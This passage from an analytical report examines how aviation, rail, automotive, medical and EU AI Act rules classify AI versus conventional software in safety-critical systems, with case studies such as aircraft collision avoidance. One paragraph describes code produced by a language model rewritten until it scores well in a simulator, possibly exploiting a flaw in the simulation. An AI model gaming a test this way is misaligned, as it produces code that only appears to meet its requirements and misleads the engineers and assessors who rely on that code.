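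This approach is slow. If ED-324 appears on its current target date, the committee will have taken seven years to cover one kind of learning at the lower levels of criticality. A second issue is meant to add techniques such as reinforcement learning, but EUROCAE does not expect even the study of what reinforcement learning needs until June 2027. Research shows a similar delay. The American report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) covers work that ended in September 2024 and describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

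EASA has moved faster by setting goals that several techniques can share. Its concept papers went from machine learning assistance to language models and symbolic AI in about five years, partly because a new technique needs only new material for the first V, not a new process. But EASA can ask for a complete knowledge base or representative scenarios sooner than anyone can agree on how to demonstrate them, so the developer and the authority still have to settle what evidence would meet each goal.

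Aviation authorities currently set these requirements project by project, as they did for model-based development and formal proof before DO-178C. If a company wanted to put a language model in a cockpit at the end of 2026, the model would fall outside the first issue of ED-324, because language models do not learn only from labelled examples, and outside the techniques covered by NPA 2025-07. The company could use the draft concept paper as a guide and ask EASA for special conditions. This route is open to any technique, but the company would risk EASA's final rules requiring something different.

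## Can a rule tell which technique a hybrid system uses?

CENELEC's table and the aviation drafts work only if an assessor can tell which technique a product uses. This is easy for a trained image network or a program with twenty hand-written rules, but harder if a product mixes the two or if engineers use one technique to produce software of another kind. The EU AI Act, from which EASA takes its definition of AI, has to make this distinction for many industries at once.

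### From a list of techniques to a test of inference

The Commission's 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software that was developed with at least one technique listed in an annex and could generate outputs, such as predictions, for objectives set by people. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a working paper with comments from Hungary, Ireland and France, reproduces the wording. The annex contained three groups of techniques: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches; and statistical, search and optimisation methods. The last group was broad enough to include a shop's sales forecast or a satnav's route search.

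The adopted Act has no such list. Under Article 3(1), an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It must have some autonomy, and it "may" adapt after deployment, so a network that stays fixed still qualifies. A definition without a list should stay valid longer. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes the drafters of the Council of Europe's AI treaty, who took a similar definition from the OECD and wanted it to remain accurate as technology changed and to separate AI from simpler software that follows rules written only by people.

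That second aim makes technique matter again. Recital 12, an explanatory passage in the EU Act, names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the techniques that enable inference. It also excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". Data Protection Report, a legal blog, points out that these two statements conflict, because people also define the rules of expert systems, which are knowledge-based.

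### Three hard cases

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), published in February and formally dated July, are meant to settle such cases. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Most parts of the definition exclude very little. For example, a program is autonomous enough if it produces an output that nobody controls by hand, and the law firm Linklaters notes in *EU – Guidance on “AI systems”* that most programs run by themselves once written. Whether a program counts as AI therefore depends almost entirely on the definition's inference requirement.

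The Commission describes four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition because they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output: some aids to mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics and simple prediction.

Logistic regression, a common way to score loan applicants, is the most disputed case. A simple version might estimate the chance of default as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3 + 0.8 × the number of missed payments. An applicant with no missed payments gets about 5%, and one with four gets 55%. The lender chooses the inputs, and a fitting procedure finds the −3 and the 0.8 from records of past loans, so the model has learned from data. But if a credit officer picked the same two numbers from experience, the program would be identical and yet based on human rules. An assessor could not tell the two programs apart without knowing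 how the numbers were chosen.

The guidelines exclude systems that improve or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression". Data Protection Report says this could exempt many credit-scoring systems from the Act. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) reads the exclusion more narrowly, arguing that the Act excludes regression used to make an optimisation run faster but covers regression used to decide who gets a public benefit. According to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), practitioners and regulators were still unsure a year after the guidelines appeared. Real scoring systems are also more complicated than the example, because partly automated software often divides inputs such as income into bands before the regression starts. The data therefore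 determine more of the model than the two numbers in the example.

Expert systems are no easier to classify. The Commission gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to tell them apart. Data Protection Report suggests that the real test may be complexity, so that basic rules fall outside the definition and complex ones fall inside, regardless of who wrote them. EASA's distinction between a reasoning engine and a traditional program at least refers to how the software works.

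The chess program in the guidelines uses minimax search. It looks several moves ahead, assumes the opponent will always choose the reply worst for it, and scores the resulting positions with a formula that programmers wrote. The Commission excludes the program because it applies predefined rules without learning from data. But an expert system does that too, and the Commission counts "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques. If the programmers replaced their scoring formula with a small trained network and kept the search, the program would presumably count as AI.

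The Commission gives two main reasons for these exclusions. It accepts that regression can infer, but says it does not go beyond "basic data processing", and treats many years of established use as one sign of this. It excludes simple predictors because of their performance, giving the example of a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's. ICCL considers both reasons strange. It also argues that the first contradicts recital 12, under which a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables learning, reasoning or modelling, so any one of the three should be enough.

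Data Protection Report suggests, more sympathetically, that the Act may be meant for new technologies whose risks people do not yet fully understand. Long use would then be relevant if it had taught people how a method fails in the use at hand, but a method's age alone does not show that it has. Banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s, and nobody would exempt a neural network from the Act for that reason. The exclusion of simple predictors is easier to defend, since anyone can work out what a program that averages seven temperatures will do. But that defence rests on the program's simplicity, which is a different property from its technique.

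### Coverage by technique, strictness by use

Once a product counts as AI, its technique does not affect its risk class. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system must first meet the definition of AI. It is then high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is such a product itself, and the product needs an outside assessment. It is also high-risk if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Most AI systems are in neither group and have no duties under the EU AI Act.

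Linklaters concludes that the vague definition may not matter much in practice, because the sophisticated technology needed for high-risk uses will often clearly be AI. Credit scoring is an exception. Suppose two lenders assess the same customers, one with a neural network and the other with logistic regression. The lender using the neural network has all the high-risk duties and faces fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, while the other may have none of these duties, although a wrong refusal does the applicant the same harm. Data Protection Report advises companies to check whether the use is high-risk before checking whether the tool is AI. This reverses the legal order but avoids much argument over whether harmless tools are AI.

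The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026 without changing its definition of AI. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It also clarified that a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

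An AI system that groups lift passengers by floor to shorten the wait is not a safety component, because its maker intends it for convenience. But if a fault in it could make the lift leave with its doors open, it is a safety component, whatever the maker intended. The amended definition therefore combines a function-based test with a hazard-based one, and neither depends on the technique used.

Technique does affect the evidence required. The Act's quality criteria apply to the training, validation and testing data of a high-risk system trained on data, but only to the testing data of one that uses no training. A new annex also classifies the competence of outside assessors by technology. One code covers symbolic AI, including search and optimisation. Five cover machine learning, mostly divided by type of data, and separate codes cover generative AI and emerging technologies such as agents.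 Assessors combine these with codes for the product, so a lift that recognises passengers by camera and then applies symbolic rules would presumably need an assessor qualified for lifts, machine learning for images and symbolic AI.

### Collision avoidance built three ways

Aircraft collision avoidance is a good test of whether such distinctions reflect real differences in evidence, because engineers have built it with three techniques. The first version tells pilots to climb or descend, while the neural networks advise unmanned aircraft to turn. But all the versions track nearby traffic and choose a manoeuvre, and bad advice from any of them could cause a collision.

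TCAS II, which airliners carry today, uses hand-written logic with thresholds that people chose and can explain. The FAA's *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011) describes how the system estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed. It tells the pilot to climb or descend when this time falls below a threshold, which ranges from 15 to 35 seconds depending on altitude.

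The logic still had a dangerous gap. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. One crew descended because TCAS told it to, and the other descended because an air traffic controller told it to. TCAS could reverse its advice during an encounter, but the version in use might not do so when both aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude. Version 7.1 corrected this. Traceability had shown which code implemented the reversal requirement, but the requirement did not cover this case.

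ACAS X, the planned successor, works out its advice by optimisation. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) describe the method in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. Engineers write a model of how aircraft are likely to move and set costs for bad outcomes, with a very high cost for a near collision and small ones for disturbing the pilot. A computer then calculates the expected cost Q of giving advice a in situation s:

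Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost, and P is the probability that the situation will be s′ at the next step. The sum runs over every possible next situation, and taking the minimum means assuming the system will give the best advice from then on. The computer starts at the end of an encounter and works backwards, storing the results in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and gives the advice with the lowest cost.

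The table involves no machine learning, but an assessor still cannot trace its entries to requirements, because nobody writes a rule for when to climb. Other checks can replace tracing. A second team can recompute the table from the same model and compare every entry. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories in the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2017), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues proved which advice is safe under stated assumptions about how aircraft move and respond. They then checked a version of ACAS X against this theorem and found cases where the system's advice conflicted with it.

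The table for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, covers about 120 million situations with five possible pieces of advice for each. That makes 600 million numbers, or 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each, which is a lot for aircraft computers. Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to approximate the table and cut the storage by a factor of 1,000. The training penalized errors more heavily if they could change which advice ranked best. In simulated encounters, the network performed better than the table.

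A network that performs well on average could still be dangerous in some group of similar situations. If it chose different advice from the table in only 0.1% of situations, that would be 120,000 situations, and they might all involve the same kind of approach. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool for proving properties of networks and uses it to look for such groups in a prototype made up of 45 networks with 300 artificial neurons each. The tool proved that all 42 networks checked never rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. It found a counterexample to another property and ran out of time on a third.

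| | TCAS II | ACAS Xu table | ACAS Xu networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the advice | Rules that people wrote | Optimisation, using a model and costs that people chose | Training on the table |
| Size | Ordinary program | About 120 million situations, 2.4 GB | 45 networks of about 13,000 parameters, under 3 MB |
| Evidence particular to this version | Tracing from requirements to code | Review of the model and costs, independent recomputation | Comparison with the table, proofs for the situations between its entries |
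| What that evidence can miss | A situation missing from the requirements | A wrong model or cost | Any error in the table, and properties the tool cannot decide |

Nothing here justifies different levels of strictness, since a collision is equally bad whichever version causes it. The differences in evidence are justified, but they do not match the usual categories. Traceability falls most when engineers replace hand-written logic with the optimised table, before anyone trains a network. The network needs the same evidence as the table, plus evidence that it approximates the table closely enough. That extra evidence is unusually easy to get, because engineers can compare the network with the table in all 120 million situations. The developer of a camera-based obstacle detector cannot make such a comparison, because there is no list of right answers for every picture. A rule for "neural networks"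 would group these two components together, although the collision avoidance network has more in common with the table.

The Commission's guidelines make the classification even odder. The table could count as AI because optimisation is on the list of AI techniques, or it could fall outside the definition as a well-established method. The networks could also fall outside it, since the Commission excludes machine learning models that approximate functions in optimisation problems while maintaining performance, and even mentions "learned approximations". A developer could argue that the networks only change how the table is stored, since both choose the aircraft's manoeuvre, although a regulator could object that choosing a manoeuvre is more than speeding up a calculation. EASA would face the same question because it uses the Act's definition.

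### Four kinds of hybrid

In the most familiar kind of hybrid, hand-written rules act on the output of a learned perception model. For example, a neural network identifies objects in a camera image, and hand-written code decides whether to brake. In rail, CENELEC's NR rating would apply to the network, and the code would have to meet the ordinary requirements. Under the AI Act, the whole system would probably count as AI, and Data Protection Report doubts that a mixture of techniques could ever be simple enough for the exclusions.

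Besides the obvious gap in evidence about the network, there can be a gap in evidence about how the parts work together. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was crossing. Discarding an object's history when its label changes makes sense if the perception system rarely changes labels. A test of average recognition accuracy and a review of the tracking code could both miss the problem.

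A developer who wanted to avoid the rules for AI could call the network a sensor and say that the hand-written code makes the decisions. This description is persuasive because it is partly true. But if the network leaves a person out of its list of objects, the code cannot take that person into account.

Engineers can also use rules to constrain a network, either while it runs or while it trains. While the network runs, a separate program can reject outputs that break a rule. An assessor can examine this program as conventional software, though the network may still produce a bad output that the rule allows. During training, engineers can penalise the network for breaking a rule, such as one that a train cannot speed up while its brakes are on. The finished network contains weights influenced by the rule but not the rule itself, and it may still break the rule in situations the training did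 not cover.

Requirements for machine learning should apply in both cases, and the separate program should also require conventional evidence. A developer might instead describe the product as "rule-based" and mention the network only as a way of tuning it. If the rule existed only during training, the developer would be claiming credit for a component that the deployed product does not contain.

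Distillation does the reverse, turning a network into rules. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained decision trees to imitate neural networks. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Because this structure is simple, they could prove that one tree never loses a toy version of Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Each tree performed as well as the network it copied.

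A distilled tree runs as ordinary code, and testers can meaningfully measure its branch coverage. But the Commission looks at how a system was built as well as how it runs, so the tree would probably count as AI under the Act. The missing evidence concerns the reasons for the tree's rules. A tree for an obstacle detector might brake for anything wider than 31.7 centimetres, and an engineer could see what the rule does but not why the threshold is 31.7 rather than 25. The developer could relabel the tree as conventional software by copying its questions into a specification and having a programmer write code to match. Every line would then trace to a requirement, but no one would have derived those requirements from the hazard.

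Conventional code written by a language model raises a similar problem. Read literally, recital 12 excludes only rules defined solely by natural persons, so it doesn't exclude rules written by a language model. The Commission also describes basic data processing as involving no learning or reasoning "at any stage of the system lifecycle". On that reading, a heating timer could become AI because a model wrote its ten lines of code. A court could avoid this absurd result by asking whether the finished timer infers anything. CENELEC's draft amendment handles the case better by treating the language model as a development tool and basing the assessment on the code it produces.

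The more useful distinction is how much of the behaviour people specified. Engineers might give a model detailed requirements for a brake controller and check the code against them as usual. Or they might tell the model to keep rewriting the controller until it scored well in a simulator. The simulator would shape the program much as data shape a network, and code that passed review could still contain a rule that works only because of a flaw in the simulation. The second developer could truthfully call the controller conventional code, as the first could. But the missing evidence is about the simulator, and requirements for conventional code might not lead an assessor to examine it.

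### How well the law resists relabelling

The Commission has anticipated one kind of relabelling, in which a provider excludes high-risk uses in its terms of service but promotes them in its examples or marketing. The exclusion alone does not take the system out of the high-risk class. A general-purpose product also counts as intended for high-risk uses if its materials do not consistently rule them out. An authority can check this by reading the provider's brochures and instructions.

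A claim about technique is harder to check. The Commission wants authorities to judge each system by its architecture and functionality, which helps against a false description but not when the description is accurate and the boundary is vague, as with the collision avoidance networks. The exclusion for simple prediction creates another loophole, because it covers systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". A developer could choose a crude measure of performance, show that a simple average does as well on it, and argue that the product is not AI. For example, an obstacle detector that always reported a clear track would be right nearly all the time, so a learned detector might look little better if measured only by how often it is right.

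Developers can also avoid the high-risk duties by putting a system on the market before the duties begin. Such a system is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Cooley, a law firm, notes that a company may keep selling new units of the same model as long as the design stays materially the same. This gives companies a reason to delay improvements that would count as significant changes.

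The safety component test is more robust because it includes the consequences of failure. Calling braking software a convenience feature does not change what happens when the brakes fail to engage. However, the test applies only to products already classified as AI, so a developer who successfully argues that its technique is not AI avoids the test entirely.

### Attaching rules to components

One reply is that rules could attach to a system's components, so nobody would need to classify the whole system. The aviation drafts take this approach, applying learning assurance only to the machine learning constituent. In a train, the image network would need evidence about its data, and the braking rules would need tracing. The European Union's AI Act leaves some room for this, since a safety component can be part of an AI system as well as a product.

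This works well when the parts are separate programs and engineers can say exactly what passes between them. It also removes any advantage in calling the network a sensor, because a learned sensor would need the same evidence. But someone still has to assess the parts together. In the Uber car, the requirement that mattered was about how perception and tracking worked together, for example that a change of label must not erase the record of a person's movement. That requirement comes from the hazard of hitting a pedestrian and would apply equally to two hand-written components.

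Some hybrids can't be divided this way. A rule used only during training is not a component of the finished network. Developers can also train perception and decision-making together, so that the two parts exchange a long list of numbers with no agreed meaning. An assessor could separate the parts on paper but could not write a requirement for either one. The whole system would have to count as one learned component, even if half of it began as conventional code.

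A component's current form can also fail to show how it was built. The distilled tree, the ACAS X table and the controller that a language model tuned in a simulator all run as ordinary programs or stored numbers. An assessor who classified them by how they run would ask for conventional evidence and might never examine the network, the cost model or the simulator. Classifying them by how they were built would subject the decision tree to the same rules as an image network, although people can read the tree and prove things about it. To choose suitable evidence, the assessor needs to know where the behaviour came from and what people can now check about it, and a single technique label does not provide both.

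## What do function-based requirements settle, and what do they leave open?

Two assessors may disagree about whether an optimised collision-avoidance table counts as AI, but both can see that it chooses manoeuvres for an aircraft. Integrity levels depend on facts like this, which engineers have used for decades to work out how safe a system must be. The levels are much less helpful for showing that a trained network is that safe.

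### From a function to a level

The industrial standard IEC 61508 defines a safety function by its purpose, which is to bring equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, in relation to a specific hazardous event. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the emergency stop as an example. For the freight train, the hazardous event is hitting something on the track, and the safe state is normally standing still. The definition also allows for non-technical measures, so a driver who watches the line can provide part of the function.

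Engineers first list the functions, such as limiting the train's speed, applying the brakes and detecting obstacles. This assumes they know the functions in advance, which may not hold for an agent that picks its own tasks while it runs. They then work out how each function could fail. The detector could miss a stalled car, detect it too late for the train to stop, or raise an alarm on an empty track. A false alarm on a freight train mostly causes delay, but on a passenger train, hard braking could injure standing passengers. A missed or late detection could kill someone on either train, so it determines the level.

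Car makers follow a similar sequence under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), engineers set a level for each hazard, assign that level to the goal of preventing the hazard, and then apply it to every requirement derived from the goal. A function-based level therefore starts from a hazard and applies to software because of the function the software performs.

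The level also depends on what else could prevent the collision. Suppose a railway relies on a driver and a detector together to meet the limit of 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour that Gleirscher and colleagues adopted. If the driver notices 99 of every 100 obstacles that the detector misses, the detector may miss one every 100,000 hours. If the detector alone controls the brakes, it may miss only one every 10 million hours.

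| Detector's role | Detector's misses that the driver catches | Misses allowed per hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to an attentive driver | 99% | 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| Advice to a driver who relies on it | 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Sole control of the brakes | None | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |

The percentages are invented, but drivers do come to rely on equipment that is usually right. ISO and IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, warns that human supervision sometimes fails to reduce risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, an autonomous car slows down for black ice, and the driver, who has not noticed the ice, sees no reason for the caution and takes over. If a train driver looks up less often after months of correct advice, the railway's target for the detector could be fifty times too loose.

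Engineers must then divide the target among the components. A failure in the camera, the recognition software or the program that commands the brakes can cause a miss, so their permitted failure rates must add up to no more than 10⁻⁷. An engineer might give the recognition software 7 × 10⁻⁸. If obstacles appear once in 10,000 hours, it would be allowed to miss seven in every 10,000 of them. In 王's *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), the standards researcher Li Bo describes a similar plan for a new international standard on AI in cars. Its drafters would start from a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours of automated driving and divide that allowance among the AI subsystems in different scenarios.

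Engineers can do all of this knowing only what the recognition software does, what happens when it fails and what other protection there is.

### The case for leaving technique out

The main argument for technology-neutral rules is that they treat products that do the same job equally. A stricter target for a learned detector could push a railway towards hand-written software that misses more people. Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, considers this from the position of a safety manager at a sensor manufacturer. A manager who used AI in a safety product today would have to defend that choice after an accident. Kindermann can imagine a time when the manager must defend not having used AI that would have prevented the accident.

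Neutral rules can also last longer. TR 5469 describes how functional safety began with functions built purely in hardware, when engineers worried mostly about random failures such as a part wearing out. As software took over these functions, engineers turned their attention to design mistakes. They could keep the idea of a safety function, but they needed new evidence.

A neutral rule also removes the incentive to describe a network as "rule-based" or a "sensor", but it gives suppliers an incentive to understate the product's role. Calling the detector "driver advice" could reduce its level from SIL 3 to SIL 1 in the table above. An assessor can at least investigate this claim by watching how drivers use the system, which is easier than settling what counts as inference.

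Legal scholars have questioned whether neutrality delivers these benefits. Bert-Jaap Koops argued in 2006 that lawmakers have to balance durability against certainty, because a law that avoids naming technologies may leave people unsure what it requires. Brad Greenberg, writing about US copyright law in 2016, objected that lawmakers cannot foresee the technologies a neutral rule will cover, so courts have to make choices the legislature never considered. A rule that a train must "reliably detect obstacles" has both problems. It would cover any future detector, but a detector's maker would not know whether missing seven in 10,000 obstacles was good enough.

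Technology-neutral rules can also contain assumptions about the technology of their time. The EU's 1999 directive on electronic signatures was meant to treat technologies equally, but its conditions for the signatures with the strongest legal effect suited the public-key cryptography then on the market. One condition was a certificate from a third party, so a signature made with an equally secure method but no certificate would not have qualified.

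Product tests can have the same weakness. TR 5469 refers to standards for sensors that detect people, which define the function by measures such as how many pixels must return a value within a stated tolerance. Such requirements can apply to any software, including AI. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan et al., 2026) gives the example of a test in which a sensor must detect a black cylinder. The test makes sense for a conventional sensor, which would presumably also detect a leg in dark trousers. A learned detector, however, might have memorised the cylinder and learned little about legs. The paper suggests that the certifying authority could prepare representative test data that the developer has never seen. This would fix the weakness without mentioning AI and would not disadvantage honest makers of hand-written detectors.

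### How medical regulators classify software

Medical regulators have gone further than most in classifying software by its role. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a framework that sorts software into four categories by its impact on patients, with IV the highest. The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and what the software's output is for.

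| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Software that diagnoses a stroke from a brain scan, so that doctors begin treatment based on its answer, would be in category IV. If it only moved suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's queue, it would be in category III. In either role, a neural network and a hand-written program would get the same category. The change in role resembles the train detector's move from controlling the brakes to advising the driver.

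The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigns devices to three legal classes by intended use and risk, but it has had to add guidance on evidence for learned software. A draft from January 2025 recommends that companies describe their training and testing data, report the software's performance for different groups of patients, and plan how to monitor it in use. A hospital's scanners and patients may differ from those in the training data, so a good average result could hide poor performance for some patients.

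Retraining created another problem, because a company that significantly changes a device normally needs a new FDA review, and developers of learned software may want to retrain it often. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a company can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, explains how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. The guidance is for AI, but the 2022 law behind it allows such plans for medical devices in general. Other software can also change often, so Congress did not need to define AI to address frequent changes.

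### What the level leaves open

A SIL 3 target limits how many obstacles the detector may miss, but an assessor still needs a reason to believe the detector meets it. Standards usually supply that reason through tables of methods like those in the rail standard. ISO 26262 has similar tables, but none of its ratings advises against a method. A developer who follows such a table will usually satisfy an assessor if the methods suit the software.

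TR 5469 goes through the tables in IEC 61508 one method at a time to show how far this holds for AI. Most kinds of testing still apply, as do error-detecting codes, which reveal whether stored data have changed, and controls on which version of the software is in use. Coding rules and restrictions on the programming language work for the software libraries that run a network but are "very difficult" to apply to the trained model. Formal proof is possible for parts of an AI system but hardly for the whole. ISO and IEC consider one design method, keeping software free of stored state, unsuitable for AI.

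Some of the methods the report lists as applicable to AI reveal little about a network's trained weights. These include tracing the software's safety requirements to its architecture and measuring code coverage of the program that describes the network. A developer could therefore complete much of the table and still leave the assessor with little confidence in the detector.

The tables do not suit all conventional software either. ISO and IEC note that some coding rules, such as the one against creating objects while a program runs, can be unsuitable for object-oriented languages. They also report that the IEC 61508 entry on AI for fault correction is under review. That entry is the counterpart of the one that became the AI row in the rail standard.

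Car makers have filled part of the gap without reference to technique. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 deals with faults, while a companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with functions that are inadequate even when nothing is broken. A camera system that works as designed but cannot see a pedestrian in low sun has this problem, whether people wrote its rules or a machine learned them. ISO/PAS 8800 adds safety requirements specifically for AI, which developers allocate to the AI system within the ordinary process. In August, the certification company TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800. It covers the management processes of a research centre at the car maker Dongfeng and does not show that any particular network is safe.

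From 20 January 2027, machinery makers will need a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a national authority, to assess safety components that fall in the EU's machine-learning category. Locherer and colleagues describe three routes. The notified body can examine a sample of a product intended for mass production, assess the company's whole quality system, or examine a single unit. The body can refuse approval under all three, but none includes an accepted method for judging a learned component. The body must also work out which products the category covers, because "self-evolving behaviour" could mean that software learned during training or that it keeps learning in use.

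Locherer and colleagues wrote when machinery makers expected to follow the AI Act's procedures as well. The Digital Omnibus has since removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, which simplifies the legal route but doesn't give the assessor a method. Locherer and colleagues also report a possible shortage of notified bodies for this work. They propose a structured argument for each product, because a developer cannot show that an AI component is safe enough just by completing a checklist.

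### Crossing the use of AI with the methods available

In TR 5469, ISO and IEC respond to this gap with an example classification grid. One axis covers how a project uses AI, and the other covers how well existing safety standards can deal with the technology. The usage levels run from A1 to D. The train examples below are illustrations.

| Usage level | How the project uses AI | Example on the train |
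|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make automated decisions | A network that applies the brakes |
| A2 | In the safety system, without making its decisions | A network that checks whether the camera lens is dirty |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A network that engineers distil into a decision tree, which then controls the brakes |
| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A language model that helps write a warning display for the driver |
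| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Advice to a driver whose own watch meets the safety target |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on a separate computer that counts trackside trees for maintenance |

The technology classes depend on what developers can demonstrate. In Class I, they can develop and review the technology using existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but developers can identify other methods that reduce the risk enough. In Class III, existing standards and known additional methods are not enough. One product can contain components from several classes. The libraries that multiply a network's weights may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

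Existing standards are enough for Class I at every usage level. Class II needs additional requirements from level A1 down to level C. ISO and IEC knew of no adequate set of requirements for Class III at any of those levels when they published the report in 2024. At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes. The grid allows AI to keep learning in operation only at level D.

The symbolic detector with twenty rules belongs in Class I, because people can review the rules as they would any other engineering knowledge. A learned detector can also belong in Class I if it is simple enough. ISO and IEC allow developers to analyse and verify numbers that came from data, and then to treat the model like one that engineers wrote. It then matters little whether a credit officer or a fitting procedure chose the two numbers in a scoring formula, as long as someone can check them against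 established knowledge. The label "AI" also matters less, because a borderline program in Class I follows the same standards as a program that nobody calls AI.

A large knowledge base or decision tree may not qualify. TR 5469 notes that decision trees, which people usually consider easy to explain, can quickly become too complex to understand in real applications. The image network is harder still, and whether it is Class II or Class III probably depends on the integrity level. If the developer can show by testing that it misses no more than one obstacle in every 100,000 hours, that could be enough for a SIL 1 warning system, which would put the network in Class II. The same evidence would be a hundred times too weak for sole control of the brakes, and if no other method closed the gap, the network would be in Class III for that job. This conclusion follows from defining Class II by the necessary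 risk reduction, though ISO and IEC do not draw it themselves.

The advisory detector is the hardest case to classify on the other side of the grid. If the driver's own watch meets the safety target without the detector, level C fits. If the railway raises the speed limit in fog because the detector is on board, the detector becomes part of the safety function. It would then be at A2, because the driver still makes the decision. Neither version reaches level D, since advice works only by influencing the driver.

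That distinction gives developers a strong reason to claim level D, because a Class III component can follow existing standards at that level but has no accepted requirements at level C. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) shows how a developer might do this. Its AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and informs the plant's operators. The developers assign it level D because a separate shutdown system, built from conventional safety logic, performs the safety function. This reasoning is convincing for the shutdown, since a wrong prediction cannot stop it from working. But if the operators also use the prediction to decide when people should leave the building, an error could still endanger someone, and level C would fit better. The freight train has no equivalent of the shutdown system, so its advisory detector has a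 weaker claim to level D than the hydrogen system.

### Objections to the grid

The usage levels do not account for how dangerous the equipment is. In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, who work on occupational safety in Germany, made this criticism of a draft. A network that stops a train and one that stops a small conveyor belt would both be at A1, even if one failure could kill several people and the other could only bruise a hand. The objection would be decisive if the grid replaced safety integrity levels (SILs), but the grid can be used alongside them to record how the project uses AI while the SIL records the danger. However, the published report gives no rule for making the additional requirements stricter as the SIL rises, so the developer and the assessor have to agree on one.

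Steimers and Bömer also object that the technology classes depend only on compliance with current or future standards, not on features of the technology. Classifying this way is partly circular, since ISO and IEC started work because the standards did not deal with AI. They suggest that the report's later discussion of properties, which covers the difficulty of fully describing a deep network, would be a better basis. Their proposal would make classification more consistent, because two assessors are more likely to agree on how many parameters a network has than on whether an adequate method exists to assure it.

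Even so, an assessor ultimately needs to know whether an adequate method exists. A classification by features would group all large image networks together even after researchers had learned to verify some of them. TR 5469 allows a network to move from Class III to Class II when methods improve, without a change to the definition of AI. The DAL C cap in the first issue of aviation's ED-324 can't reflect the same progress until a new edition is published.

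For Class II, TR 5469 sets out a procedure for finding the missing evidence. Developers look separately at how the system acquires data, how it derives knowledge from them and how it produces an output. At each stage they choose the properties they need, then methods for achieving them, then criteria for accepting the results. For the obstacle detector's output, they might choose robustness to rain, test it with pictures taken in increasingly heavy rain, and accept a miss rate that fits the 7 × 10⁻⁸ allocation. The criteria must also fit a general principle for accepting risk that applies to any technology. One such principle, known by its French initials, GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces, so a driverless train might be compared with one that has a driver.

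### From report to requirements

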